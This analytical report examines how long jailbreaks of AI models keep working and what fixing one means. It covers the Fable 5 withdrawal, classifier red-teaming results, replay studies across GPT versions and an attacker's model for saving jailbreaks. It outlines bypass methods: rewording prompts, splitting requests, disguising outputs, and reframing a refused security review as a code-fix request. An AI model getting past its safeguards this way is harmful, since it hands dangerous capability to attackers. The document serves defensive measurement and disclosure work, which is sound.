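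Easier discovery has different consequences when the number of flaws is limited. In the Goel-Okumoto model, better tools raise b, the rate at which each remaining flaw is found, but don't change N, the total number of flaws. With b at 0.2 per year, people find 18% of a program's flaws in the first year. With b at 2, they find 86%. If the vendor does most of the searching, the program soon runs short of flaws that such tools can find. If attackers search first, users face a burst of attacks and then a quieter period. In both cases the lifecycle runs faster, but its dates still mean the same thing. This holds only as long as developers don't add flaws faster than the tools remove them.

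Cheaper search for jailbreaks doesn't help operators to a comparable degree as long as each repair blocks only a small share of them. If an operator used AI to find and block a million variants of the kind that work on Grok 4.5, more than five million would remain, unless its repairs also blocked variants it had never seen.

AI may also change the software statistics. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered when two parties found it with the same automated tool, and noted that attackers are likely to use any widely available tool. If thousands of people now use the same few AI models to search the same programs, they will probably find many of the same flaws. The rediscovery rate would then rise above 12.7%, and secret vulnerabilities would last less than the 6.9 years that RAND calculated from records ending in 2016.

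## What it means to fix a jailbreak

The number of flaws in a program shrinks only if repairs remove flaws for good, which software developers can usually verify. Suppose the X-ray program in the hospital example lets outsiders read the archive because it never checks who is asking. The developer adds the check and writes a regression test, a small program that makes the forbidden request and fails if the archive opens. The test fails on the old version and passes on the new one. The company runs it on every later version, so if someone accidentally deletes the check, the developers find out before the hospitals do.

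A test covers only the requests its author thought of, but the developer can also read the code and confirm that every route to the archive passes through the new check. The operator of an AI model can run tests after fixing a jailbreak but has no such code to read.

### Patching, remediating and mitigating

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring et al., 2023) distinguishes three ways to respond to a flaw in an AI system, though machine learning engineers tend to lump them together. Patching removes the flaw. Remediation includes patching and taking the system out of service. Mitigation leaves the flaw in place but makes attacks on it rarer or less damaging.

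Most responses to a jailbreak are mitigations by these definitions.

| Response | What the operator changes | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The model's parameters | Attempted patch |
| Retrain a classifier | The screening around the model | Mitigation |
| Block known prompts | A list of forbidden text | Mitigation |
| Ban accounts | Who may use the model | Mitigation |
| Withdraw the model | Whether anyone may use it | Remediation |

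The second and third rows are open to argument. Musser and colleagues allow that filtering inputs can count as a patch when the flaw lies in a larger system built around a model. An operator could argue that it sells the whole system, and that the system no longer gives the harmful answer. But the model would still give that answer to anyone who got a differently worded request past the filter.

Retraining the model is the closest equivalent to a code patch, but it is hard to tell when it has worked. Musser and colleagues report that formally defining an AI patch has proved difficult, and that some definitions do not guarantee the flaw is gone. Retraining can also be expensive, make the model worse at ordinary tasks and introduce new flaws. Musser and colleagues expected AI developers to rely more on mitigation than software vendors do, and to keep systems with known flaws online.

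Researchers have since tried smaller repairs. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) adds a small trained component to an existing model. On two open models, Gemma 9B and Mistral 7B, it cut the success rate of three attack methods from 100% to 0%. All three methods were public before the patch existed, so the results do not show how well it would resist an attack designed to beat it. *PatchBench* (2026) is a benchmark for another kind of small repair, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. It starts from a failure the model has produced, then checks two things that tests of overall robustness can miss: whether the repair also works on paraphrased, reformatted and translated versions of the prompt, and whether the model still answers harmless prompts that look similar.

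Classifiers are easier to retrain than the model, but they need upkeep. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a jailbreak detector that was trained on one month of labeled data and got worse over the next nine as attackers changed their methods. Regular retraining counteracted the decline. A software patch doesn't need this maintenance to keep a flaw fixed.

### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026 a single reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and then to a new classifier, and most of the dates are public. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The same day, it gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, government agencies, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands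 of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 on open-source programs with known flaws and on new programs with flaws they had planted. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure whom Anthropic asked to read Amazon's report, described the test in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused to review the programs for security problems. When the researchers asked it to fix the code instead, it did, and after several manual steps they had scripts that tested the patches. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the model had to find the flaws to fix them, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws in other people's software.

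Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon then called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to do it.

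At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had given Amazon's researchers nothing special. Even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Kahn reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter making a similar case. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none of them reached Mythos's level. These positions are compatible, since the outputs in Amazon's report may have been commonplace while officials worried about what else the same jailbreak might get from a stronger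 model.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier trained to block the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

When the classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration, so the repair did little to keep the capabilities in Amazon's report from attackers. Its main value would be in stopping attackers from using the technique to get capabilities that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks.

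Even with this many dates, the time to fix is unclear. Counting from Amazon's calls on 11 June, it was one day if withdrawing the model counts as a fix, and 20 days if the fix is the new classifier reaching users. Under VTEM, the count would start when the vendor learned of the problem, but Kahn found it unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Moussouris thought there was nothing to fix and said the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because defenders need a model that can repair code and test the repair, and any attempt to block this would make the model worse for them.

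### What a 99% block rate leaves open

The 99% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counted as a case. Its announcement does not give the number of test prompts or specify whether they repeated Amazon's wording, paraphrased it or applied it to other programs. Even with a perfect score, Anthropic would need about 300 test prompts to support a claim of 99%, by the rule of three.

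Retries could matter a great deal. If every attempt has the same 1% chance of getting past the classifier, a patient attacker will probably succeed within 100 tries. If the classifier always misses the same 1% of programs, retrying doesn't help. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, but a block rate doesn't measure how harmful those answers are.

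The figure also doesn't cover an attacker who learns about the new classifier and looks for a request it wasn't trained on, or the next model, which may respond differently to the same prompt.

Anthropic gave no figure for the false alarms. Because nearly all coding requests are harmless, a small increase in the false-alarm rate affects many people. Suppose users send 10 million coding requests a day, 100 of which are attempts to misuse the model with this technique. If a new classifier stops 99 of the 100 but raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, it blocks about 10,000 more harmless requests a day, or roughly 100 for each attempt it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the 99 attempts would have achieved.

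### A fix with four parameters

These gaps suggest a definition. A claim that a jailbreak is fixed should state four things:

- the fix threshold θ, the success rate below which the jailbreak counts as fixed
- the set of variants V on which the operator tested the repair
- the number of attempts n that the attacker gets with each variant
- the false-positive cost f, the largest share of harmless requests that the operator is willing to block

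Let p_v be the chance that one attempt with variant v succeeds after the repair. If attempts are independent, the jailbreak is fixed when

average over v in V of [1 − (1 − p_v)ⁿ] ≤ θ,

and the safeguards block no more than a share f of harmless requests. A cautious operator could replace the average with the worst variant, since that is the one an attacker will look for.

Suppose an operator repairs a jailbreak two days after receiving a report. The reported prompt and 17 of its variants now each work on 0.1% of attempts, but two other variants each still work on 10%. The chance of at least one success is as follows.

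| Tested on | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported prompt only | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| All 20 prompts, average | 1.1% | 7.4% | 18.6% |
| Worst variant | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

With a threshold of 5%, the jailbreak is fixed in three of the nine cells. Now suppose a better classifier on day 30 lowers every variant's success rate to 0.01% per attempt, which brings all nine cells below 5%. The time to fix is then either 2 days or 30 days, depending on the test, even though the dates and measurements are the same.

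The fourth parameter prevents an operator from passing the test by blocking almost everything. Withdrawing a model stops every variant, however many attempts are made, but it also blocks every harmless request. In these terms, Moussouris's objection is that she believes no repair can stop the technique in Amazon's report without causing more false positives than defenders should accept. The new classifier shows that Anthropic could block the technique as reported, but it also raises more false alarms on ordinary coding, which is the kind of damage Luta Security predicted.

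Operators can also change the false-positive rate after a fix. In August 2026 Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards and cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. An update like that could let a jailbreak work again if a stricter classifier had been blocking it, so the operator would need to retest the jailbreak before still calling it fixed.

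In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose an independent organization that would take in jailbreak reports, coordinate repairs and publish the time to fix for each model. Unless the organization also set the four parameters, the operator with the shortest published time could be one that tested only the reported prompt, and only once.

### The dispute over how fixable jailbreaks are

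Google excludes jailbreaks from the program that pays outside researchers for finding flaws in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. One reason Google gives is that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It asks users to report them through feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides have an interest in the position they take. Calling the problem long-term gives a company an excuse for not responding to individual reports, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests developers' safeguards.

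The best early evidence for Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply is *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which measured how well a simulated operator could stop new attacks after seeing a few successful examples of each of six jailbreak strategies. The operator protected three models, including GPT-4o, with a classifier that screened inputs. For each strategy, another language model wrote 1,000 imitations of the examples, aimed at different harmful requests. The best of five defenses retrained the classifier on the examples, the imitations and a similar number of harmless prompts.

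With one example per strategy, this defense cut the ASR, here the share of attack prompts that worked, by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind. The ASR fell by 93.6% on variants that Peng and colleagues had prepared but the operator never saw, some of which used a different code or an extra layer of disguise. The classifier refused only slightly more ordinary requests than before. Without the imitations, the average ASR across both kinds of attack was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

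A defense that filtered prompts by text patterns also cut the ASR more than 15-fold on familiar attacks, but it did much worse on the unseen variants. An operator who tested both defenses only on attacks like those reported would have underestimated the difference between them.

The experiment shows that one repair can stop attacks the operator has never seen. But the researchers chose the variants in advance, so no attacker could study the retrained classifier and try again. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the defense works may design attacks around it. They also assume that the operator notices successful jailbreaks soon and that no single answer does great harm. If one answer could do serious damage, repairing the classifier the next day would be too late to prevent it.

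Anthropic's classifiers are a harder test, because people were paid to attack each new version. The first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules, so it could respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating more examples. Further testing uncovered two general ways around this design. Some attacks broke up the harmful request to hide it from the input classifier, while others disguised the answer so that the output classifier couldn't recognize it without seeing the question.

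Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). It worked better but used 50% more compute. Two later versions reduced the compute by screening all traffic with a lighter check first and passing only suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity.

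The attackers tried to get dangerous answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
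|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

This comes closer than the Fable 5 announcement to stating all four parameters. It gives a threshold, the number of attempts and the burden of false positives. The set of variants is open to whatever the attackers could invent, which makes the test more realistic than a fixed list would.

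The vulnerability counts are small, however. If the final system had been no better than the earlier design, attackers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 queries, less than half the earlier rate, which is harder to attribute to chance. The comparison is also weaker because the classifiers protected different Claude models and Anthropic changed the questions and payments partway through.

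In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, no attacker found a method that got the final system to answer all eight questions in that much detail. Nobody in the paid program found one for the two-stage system either, but expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A failure to find a universal jailbreak therefore applies to a particular group of attackers as well as to a number of attempts.

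The final system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the system in the 2025 paper. Making an existing classifier stricter usually blocks more harmless requests, but a better classifier can catch more attacks while blocking fewer harmless requests. The extra false alarms after the Fable 5 repair may therefore be partly a result of building the repair in under three weeks.

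Google is right that lasting improvement takes sustained work. About a year passed between Anthropic's two papers, and the second system needed a new design as well as new examples. Even sustained work doesn't guarantee that a model has no universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues found none for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported one that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

Jailbreak reports are still worth accepting. An operator can use a handful of examples to block the reported class of attack while the longer work continues, and Anthropic redesigned its classifiers because testers had shown it where the old ones failed. Google could use such reports, because many of the expert-built jailbreaks in Timm and colleagues' tests worked on its Gemini 3.1 Pro.

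Neither side's argument covers Moussouris's kind of case, in which an attacker and a defender send the same program with the same request to repair it. The difference lies in who they are and what they will do with the answer. More examples help a classifier only if harmful requests differ from harmless ones in some way it can detect, so retraining it will not help here, though checking users' identities may.

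### Software fixes also fail

A software engineer might object that this holds jailbreak repairs to a standard that many patches don't meet. In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 26 cases in which the first fix for a Linux kernel security flaw was incomplete or wrong. Most of the faulty fixes went uncorrected for 50 to 200 days. In one that lasted 1,564 days, a developer had cleared the same piece of memory twice and missed the one next to it, which kept leaking data.

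Liu and colleagues found the cases by searching vulnerability databases for words such as "incomplete" and "incorrect", so they probably missed many. They cite an earlier study in which 12% of security fixes were incomplete. If that figure is typical, the date of the first patch is the wrong end date for about one vulnerability in eight.

Some of the failures closely resemble what happens with jailbreaks. In one group, developers understood the flaw and fixed it where it was reported, but overlooked similar code elsewhere. A 2016 fix covered several of the Linux kernel's file systems but missed tmpfs. In 2017, developers fixed another flaw for a dozen types of processor, but when Linux gained support for another type in 2018, the new code copied the old mistake. Liu and colleagues found this by comparing the patches for 1,615 kernel vulnerabilities and looking for similar code that a patch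 had missed.

They could do that because the kernel has a finite list of file systems and processor types, and somebody can check every one. After repairing tmpfs, developers could confirm that its code contained the missing check. In terms of the four parameters, a correct patch allows a threshold of zero for any number of attempts and every input that reaches the repaired code, usually without blocking any legitimate use. If a patch is faulty, developers can identify where in the code it fails and correct it in the next patch. That is also why researchers can say that 12% of software fixes were incomplete. An equivalent percentage for jailbreaks would depend on which variants the researchers tried and how many times.

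## How long a jailbreak keeps working

A correct patch removes a software flaw from a product, but a jailbreak's success rate can fall in stages and later rise again. How long a jailbreak lasts therefore depends on the success rate below which it no longer counts as working. To measure how long jailbreaks last, researchers need replay tests, which rerun a stored set of jailbreaks on each later model or version of the safeguards.

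### One jailbreak, several lifetimes

Suppose testers try a jailbreak every month, once on each of the same 200 harmful requests. Over five months its attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests on which it works, is 0.80, 0.80, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.20.

| Fix threshold | Fixed | Reopened | Months in which it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Month 3 | No | 1 and 2 |
| 0.1 | Month 4 | Month 5 | 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
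| 0.01 | Never | – | All five |

With a threshold of 0.01, the testers know only that the jailbreak lasted at least five months, which makes it a censored observation. With a threshold of 0.1, the meaning of "lifetime" is unclear. The lifetime is three months if it ends at the first fix, four if it includes only the months in which the jailbreak worked, and at least five if it runs until the jailbreak last worked. The Kaplan-Meier method, which Ablon applied to secret software flaws, allows only the first definition because it treats the end of every lifetime as permanent.

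Some apparent reopenings are noise. If the testers had used 20 requests instead of 200, an ASR of 0.05 followed by 0.20 would mean one success and then four. A gap at least that large arises by chance about a third of the time. Larger tests can also produce false reopenings when the true success rate is close to the threshold. A jailbreak with a constant true success rate of 10% would score below 10% in about 45% of tests with 100 requests, so it would seem to be fixed and then reopened every few months. Testers could avoid most of these errors by using two thresholds, for example declaring a jailbreak fixed below 5% and reopened only above 15%.

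### Replays on GPT-3.5

The clearest published replay of jailbreaks across model versions is in *Do Anything Now* (2023). Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites, and grouped them by similar wording. They then ran 55 prompts from the 11 major groups and 129 from smaller ones on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT at the time.

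| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Major groups, average | Major groups, best prompt | Smaller groups, average | Smaller groups, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The prompts worked almost as well in June as in March, then most stopped working after a single version change. On the November version, 39 of the 55 major prompts had an attack success rate below 10%. The other 16 would still count as working at that threshold.

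The success rate without a jailbreak is high because the test included requests that GPT-3.5 often answered anyway, such as requests for legal opinions. It stayed at about 41% throughout, so by November the average jailbreak did much worse than asking directly. When Shen and colleagues combined the failed prompts with harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, the model still refused, apparently because of the jailbreak's wording rather than the harmful request. A replay test therefore needs a baseline without the jailbreak. Otherwise a prompt with an ASR of 35% seems to partly work, even though the attacker would succeed more often without it.

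A safeguard that recognizes wording is easy to get around by changing the wording. On the November version, the 55 exact prompts had mostly stopped working, but many close variants still worked. Six simple ways of rewording the prompts raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 10% to between 27% and 39%, and the best prompt's ASR rose from 48% to as high as 86%. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original prompt.

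*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu et al., 2024) found a similar split when it tested attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. On 16 February 2024, OpenAI switched the default GPT-3.5 from its June 2023 version to one from January 2024. Prompts written by people lost most of their effect, as did most attacks that disguised the request by encoding or translating it. Three automated methods, GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, remained relatively effective. These methods write new prompts and keep the ones that work, so a safeguard trained on old wording is less likely to recognize them.

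GPT-4's version stayed the same throughout, and the attacks' success on it was more stable. Success still fluctuated slightly on both models while the version name was unchanged. Chu and colleagues suspect unannounced updates, but randomness in the models' answers could also explain changes of that size.

### New versions that reopen old jailbreaks

In *Robustness Over Time* (2026), Liu, Cong and colleagues ran the same three automated jailbreak methods on successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The study's 2023 preprint, since revised, gives the share of requests that each version rejected. Counting every other response as a success gives each version's jailbreak success rate.

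| Version | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | No jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 86% | 75% | 71% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 44% | 64% | 61% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 75% | 77% | 71% | 3% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 79% | 50% | 38% | 46% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 66% | 45% | 31% | 9% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 46% | 32% | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 86% | 37% | 28% | 31% |
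| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 78% | 89% | 79% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 54% | 78% | 73% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 45% | 78% | 65% | 28% |

GPTFuzz became less effective over three versions of GPT-4, then worked better on the fourth than on the first. If a jailbreak counts as fixed when its success rate falls below 50%, OpenAI fixed GPTFuzz in January 2024 and reopened it in April. If the rate has to fall below 10%, OpenAI never fixed any of the three methods on any of these models.

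GPT-3.5 also became easier to jailbreak again. The November 2023 version resisted all three methods better than the June version, but the January version lost most or all of that gain. Many users never had the November protection, because the default model went straight from the June version to the January one. How long a jailbreak kept working on "GPT-3.5" therefore depended on which versions a person used.

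The November version may have been stricter but less useful. It classified movie reviews as positive or negative with 19% accuracy, compared with 87% for the June version and 74% for the January one, partly because it often ignored the required answer format. Liu and colleagues suggest a trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and performing other tasks. They also trained a small Qwen model on about 20,000 safety examples, which made it better at resisting jailbreaks but worse at three of the classification tasks. An operator that later restores this kind of lost performance may unintentionally make jailbreaks work again.

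Other model families show no steady trend either. Between the 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, PAIR's success rate fell from 58% to 50%, while TAP's rose from 43% to 53%. Newer small Qwen models resisted the attacks better than older small ones, but newer large Qwen models did not.

These are lifetimes of methods. Each method generated prompts for the version it was attacking, so the results do not show whether a particular prompt from June 2023 worked again in April 2024. The researchers also ran weekly tests, which could have dated changes more precisely, but they left jailbreaks out to save time.

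### What *JailbreaksOverTime* measures

*JailbreaksOverTime* doesn't record how long jailbreaks kept working. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks dated from February to December 2023, but the researchers simulated 3,000 of them. They took 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which prompts worked, and drew ten a day at random, so each of the 76 appears about 39 times on average. About half the draws favored the prompts with the most votes, and the other half favored those gaining votes fastest. The dates of the draws therefore reflect a prompt's popularity, and nobody checked whether it still worked on any model on those days.

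In data meant to show how a jailbreak detector performs over time, the share of jailbreaks that the detector missed without retraining rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Weekly retraining on the detector's own past judgments was enough to keep up with the jailbreaks, so the researchers infer that universal jailbreaks change slowly. Some of that slowness comes from the simulation, which kept drawing from the same 76 prompts.

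### Replays on recent models

Few published studies have replayed older jailbreaks on models from the past year, and those studies are small. Failure First, an AI safety research program, wrote 64 test cases in attack styles used between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex complied with none of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with almost none, although Anthropic's filters stopped 18 before they reached the model. Newer models have since replaced both.

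The old styles had no successes in 64 tries on GPT-5.2 Codex, so the 95% upper limit on their average success rate is about 4.6%. They are dead on that model if "dead" means a success rate below 10%, but 64 tries are too few to show whether the rate is below 1%. The average can also be low even if one case works fairly often.

Small models did worse. Tested on 25 cases each, Llama 3.2 complied with 16% and the smallest version of DeepSeek-R1 with 36%. The DeepSeek model did not refuse even a well-known prompt from December 2022, though its answer was vague and largely wrong. A prompt that no longer works on the leading models can therefore still work, word for word, on a weaker model released years after the prompt.

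The choice of grader could have reversed the main result. A keyword-matching grader gave success rates of 75% for GPT-5.2 Codex and 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it counted long, structured refusals as help. The near-zero figures come from an AI judge, and nobody had checked its verdicts on these two models against human verdicts. Changing graders partway through a series of replays could make a jailbreak appear fixed when the model's behavior hasn't changed.

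FAR.AI's 2026 tests include two more replays of older jailbreaks on newer models. The old DeepSeek jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The expert-built jailbreaks for Grok stopped being universal in biology between versions 4.3 and 4.5 but did about as well or better in the other domains. A jailbreak can therefore stop working in one harm domain and keep working in another. This matters most for the broadest attacks, a few of which worked in as many as four domains, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave.

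### Why families outlive prompts

A family of jailbreaks keeps working as long as any of its variants does. Suppose each variant has a half-life of two months, meaning that a variant that works now has a 50% chance of still working two months later, and that operators block variants independently. A family of ten variants then has an even chance of lasting at least 7.8 months, and a family of 1,000 at least 21 months.

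Operators often block many variants of a jailbreak at once, which shortens the measured lifetime of the whole family, but attackers also lengthen it by adding new variants. Shen and colleagues found 28 user accounts that kept revising jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days. The median lifetime reported for a family therefore partly depends on how many variants the study included and how hard people worked to maintain them.

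The jailbreaks that researchers can replay are also a biased sample, because most are public and operators can train against them. The GPT-3.5 results fit this explanation. Between the June and November versions, prompts from the major groups lost 85% of their average attack success rate, and prompts from smaller groups lost 74%. Three of the less common prompts still worked on more than 80% of requests. A jailbreak that its finder has kept secret might last even longer.

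RAND could study secret software flaws because BUSBY shared its records. Nobody has published a comparable history of a private collection of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies' jailbreak reporting programs almost always require nondisclosure agreements, which can indefinitely stop the finder from telling governments or other developers. These agreements also keep data on how long jailbreaks work out of the public record.

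Retesting a secret jailbreak can also shorten the time it keeps working. A researcher can test a software exploit on an isolated computer, but testing a jailbreak on a hosted model means sending it to the company that wants to block it.

### Saving a jailbreak for a stronger model

An attacker with a secret jailbreak faces a similar problem, because using it may expose it. A 2026 blog post, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, argues that some attackers may hold theirs back until more capable models arrive. If so, the attacks people observe today make safeguards look stronger than they are.

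The post models the choice with two numbers. One is the jailbreak's half-life h, the time after which it has a 50% chance of still working. The other is the doubling time t of AI capability. Each doubling adds one unit to the value of a working jailbreak, so one that would earn a criminal $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting d months, relative to using the jailbreak now, is

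U(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t).

Each further month of waiting costs the attacker a share (ln 2)/h of this value and adds a share 1/(t + d). The two balance when

d = h/ln 2 − t,

and if that is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. Since h/ln 2 is the average life of something with half-life h and a constant hazard, the rule is to wait for the jailbreak's average life minus one doubling time.

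The post bases its doubling time on a measure from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR tracks the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. The post uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, but METR's newer estimate, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), is about 3.6 months. The results below use the newer figure.

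| Half-life | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value compared with immediate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | – | Same |
| 12 months | 14 months | 45% | 2.2 times |
| 60 months | 83 months | 38% | 9.2 times |

The half-life matters far more here than the doubling time. Going back to a doubling time of 4.3 months shortens the two delays by less than a month. Waiting is worthwhile only if the half-life is above about 2.5 months, and a two-year wait requires a half-life of at least 19 months.

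The post doesn't estimate a half-life for jailbreaks. Its only survival figure is RAND's estimate, cited in a footnote, that secret software flaws have a median life of about five years. Applying that figure to jailbreaks gives the delay of 83 months, or nearly seven years, in the bottom row.

The GPT-3.5 replay suggests a best delay of weeks or months rather than years. If all 55 major prompts had an ASR above 10% in March 2023, the 16 that remained above it in November imply a half-life of about 4.6 months and a best delay of three months. If we count only from the June version, the half-life is 2.7 months and the best delay is about nine days. These estimates are crude because they fit a smooth curve to one sudden drop, and they come from public prompts on an old language model. But they are the right kind of evidence for estimating the delay.

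RAND's figure also doesn't account for the operator training a new model, which can stop a secret jailbreak from working even if nobody has discovered it. A secret software flaw usually lasts until somebody finds it, although developers sometimes remove one by accident. Suppose attackers can keep a jailbreak secret with a half-life of five years, but a new model replaces the old one every six months and half of all jailbreaks fail to carry over each time. The combined half-life is then about 5.5 months, and the best delay falls from 83 months to about four months.

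The gain in capability and the risk of losing the jailbreak both come largely from new models, so the attacker's main choice may be whether to wait for the next release. If that release is six months away, a working jailbreak will be worth 1 + 6/3.6, or about 2.7, times as much as it is now. Waiting is then the better choice if the jailbreak has more than a 37.5% chance of working on the new model. Replay tests can measure that chance. In the GPT-3.5 data, the average attack success rate fell only slightly from the March version to the June version, but at most 16 of the 55 major prompts (29%) still had a success rate above 10% on the November version.

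The result also depends on the post's assumption that each capability doubling adds one unit to the jailbreak's value. If each doubling instead doubled the value, the expected value would be 2^(d/t − d/h). Whenever h was greater than t, waiting longer would always increase the expected value, so there would be no best delay. The post includes the caveat that value could grow faster than assumed, or level off.

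It also treats the half-life and the growth of capability as independent, but they may not be. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of models, with one model in each pair trying to jailbreak the other, and found that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Someone who saves an automated attack may therefore need to upgrade the model that runs it. The link is weaker when people do the attacking. Davies reports that differences in capability explain only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks.

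The model does not account for how hard it is to find a replacement. An attacker who can find a new universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for around a hundred dollars has little reason to protect an old one. Replacement may be quick even where defenses have improved. According to Davies, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, but seven hours is still very short compared with a seven-year wait. Saving a jailbreak makes most sense against models such as Claude Fable 5, where a replacement would be hard to find, but an old jailbreak also seems least likely to work on those models.

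If some attackers do follow the model's strategy, they will use short-lived jailbreaks immediately and save the ones they expect to last. Operators who calculate a median lifetime from the attacks they observe will then underestimate how long jailbreaks survive, because the longest-lived ones will be missing from their data.

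## From a working jailbreak to harm

How long a jailbreak keeps working matters to the public only if working jailbreaks lead to harm. A successful software exploit has already violated the victim's security, whereas a successful jailbreak has violated only the AI operator's policy and has not yet harmed anyone else.

### The steps between bypass and harm

For a jailbroken model's advice to cause harm, five things have to happen. The jailbreak gets past the safeguards (B). The answer is correct and complete enough to use (Q). It takes the attacker further than other available tools would (G). The attacker acts on it (A), and the action succeeds (H). The probability of all five is

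P(B) × P(Q | B) × P(G | B, Q) × P(A | B, Q, G) × P(H | B, Q, G, A),

where each factor is the chance of one step given that the earlier ones have happened.

Suppose a jailbreak gets an answer to 80% of requests, and 70% of those answers are good enough to use. Of the usable answers, 10% give users something they could not have got elsewhere. Users act on 2% of these, and a quarter of their attempts succeed. About 0.028% of requests, or one in 3,600, would then lead to harm. Now suppose the requests come from a committed armed group that acts on 80% of such answers. The risk per request would rise 40-fold, to about 1.1%, even though the model, the jailbreak and the jailbreak's lifecycle record would be the same.

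The evidence gets thinner further along the chain.

| Step | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Getting past the safeguards | Success rates and costs for many models and harm domains |
| A correct, usable answer | Accuracy on harmless or exam-style substitutes |
| A gain over other tools | Comparisons with other models in individual cases |
| Acting on the answer | Known cases, with no count of the people who did nothing |
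| A successful attack | Outcomes in some of the known cases |

These measurements come from different jailbreaks, models and users, so multiplying them together would not give a meaningful probability.

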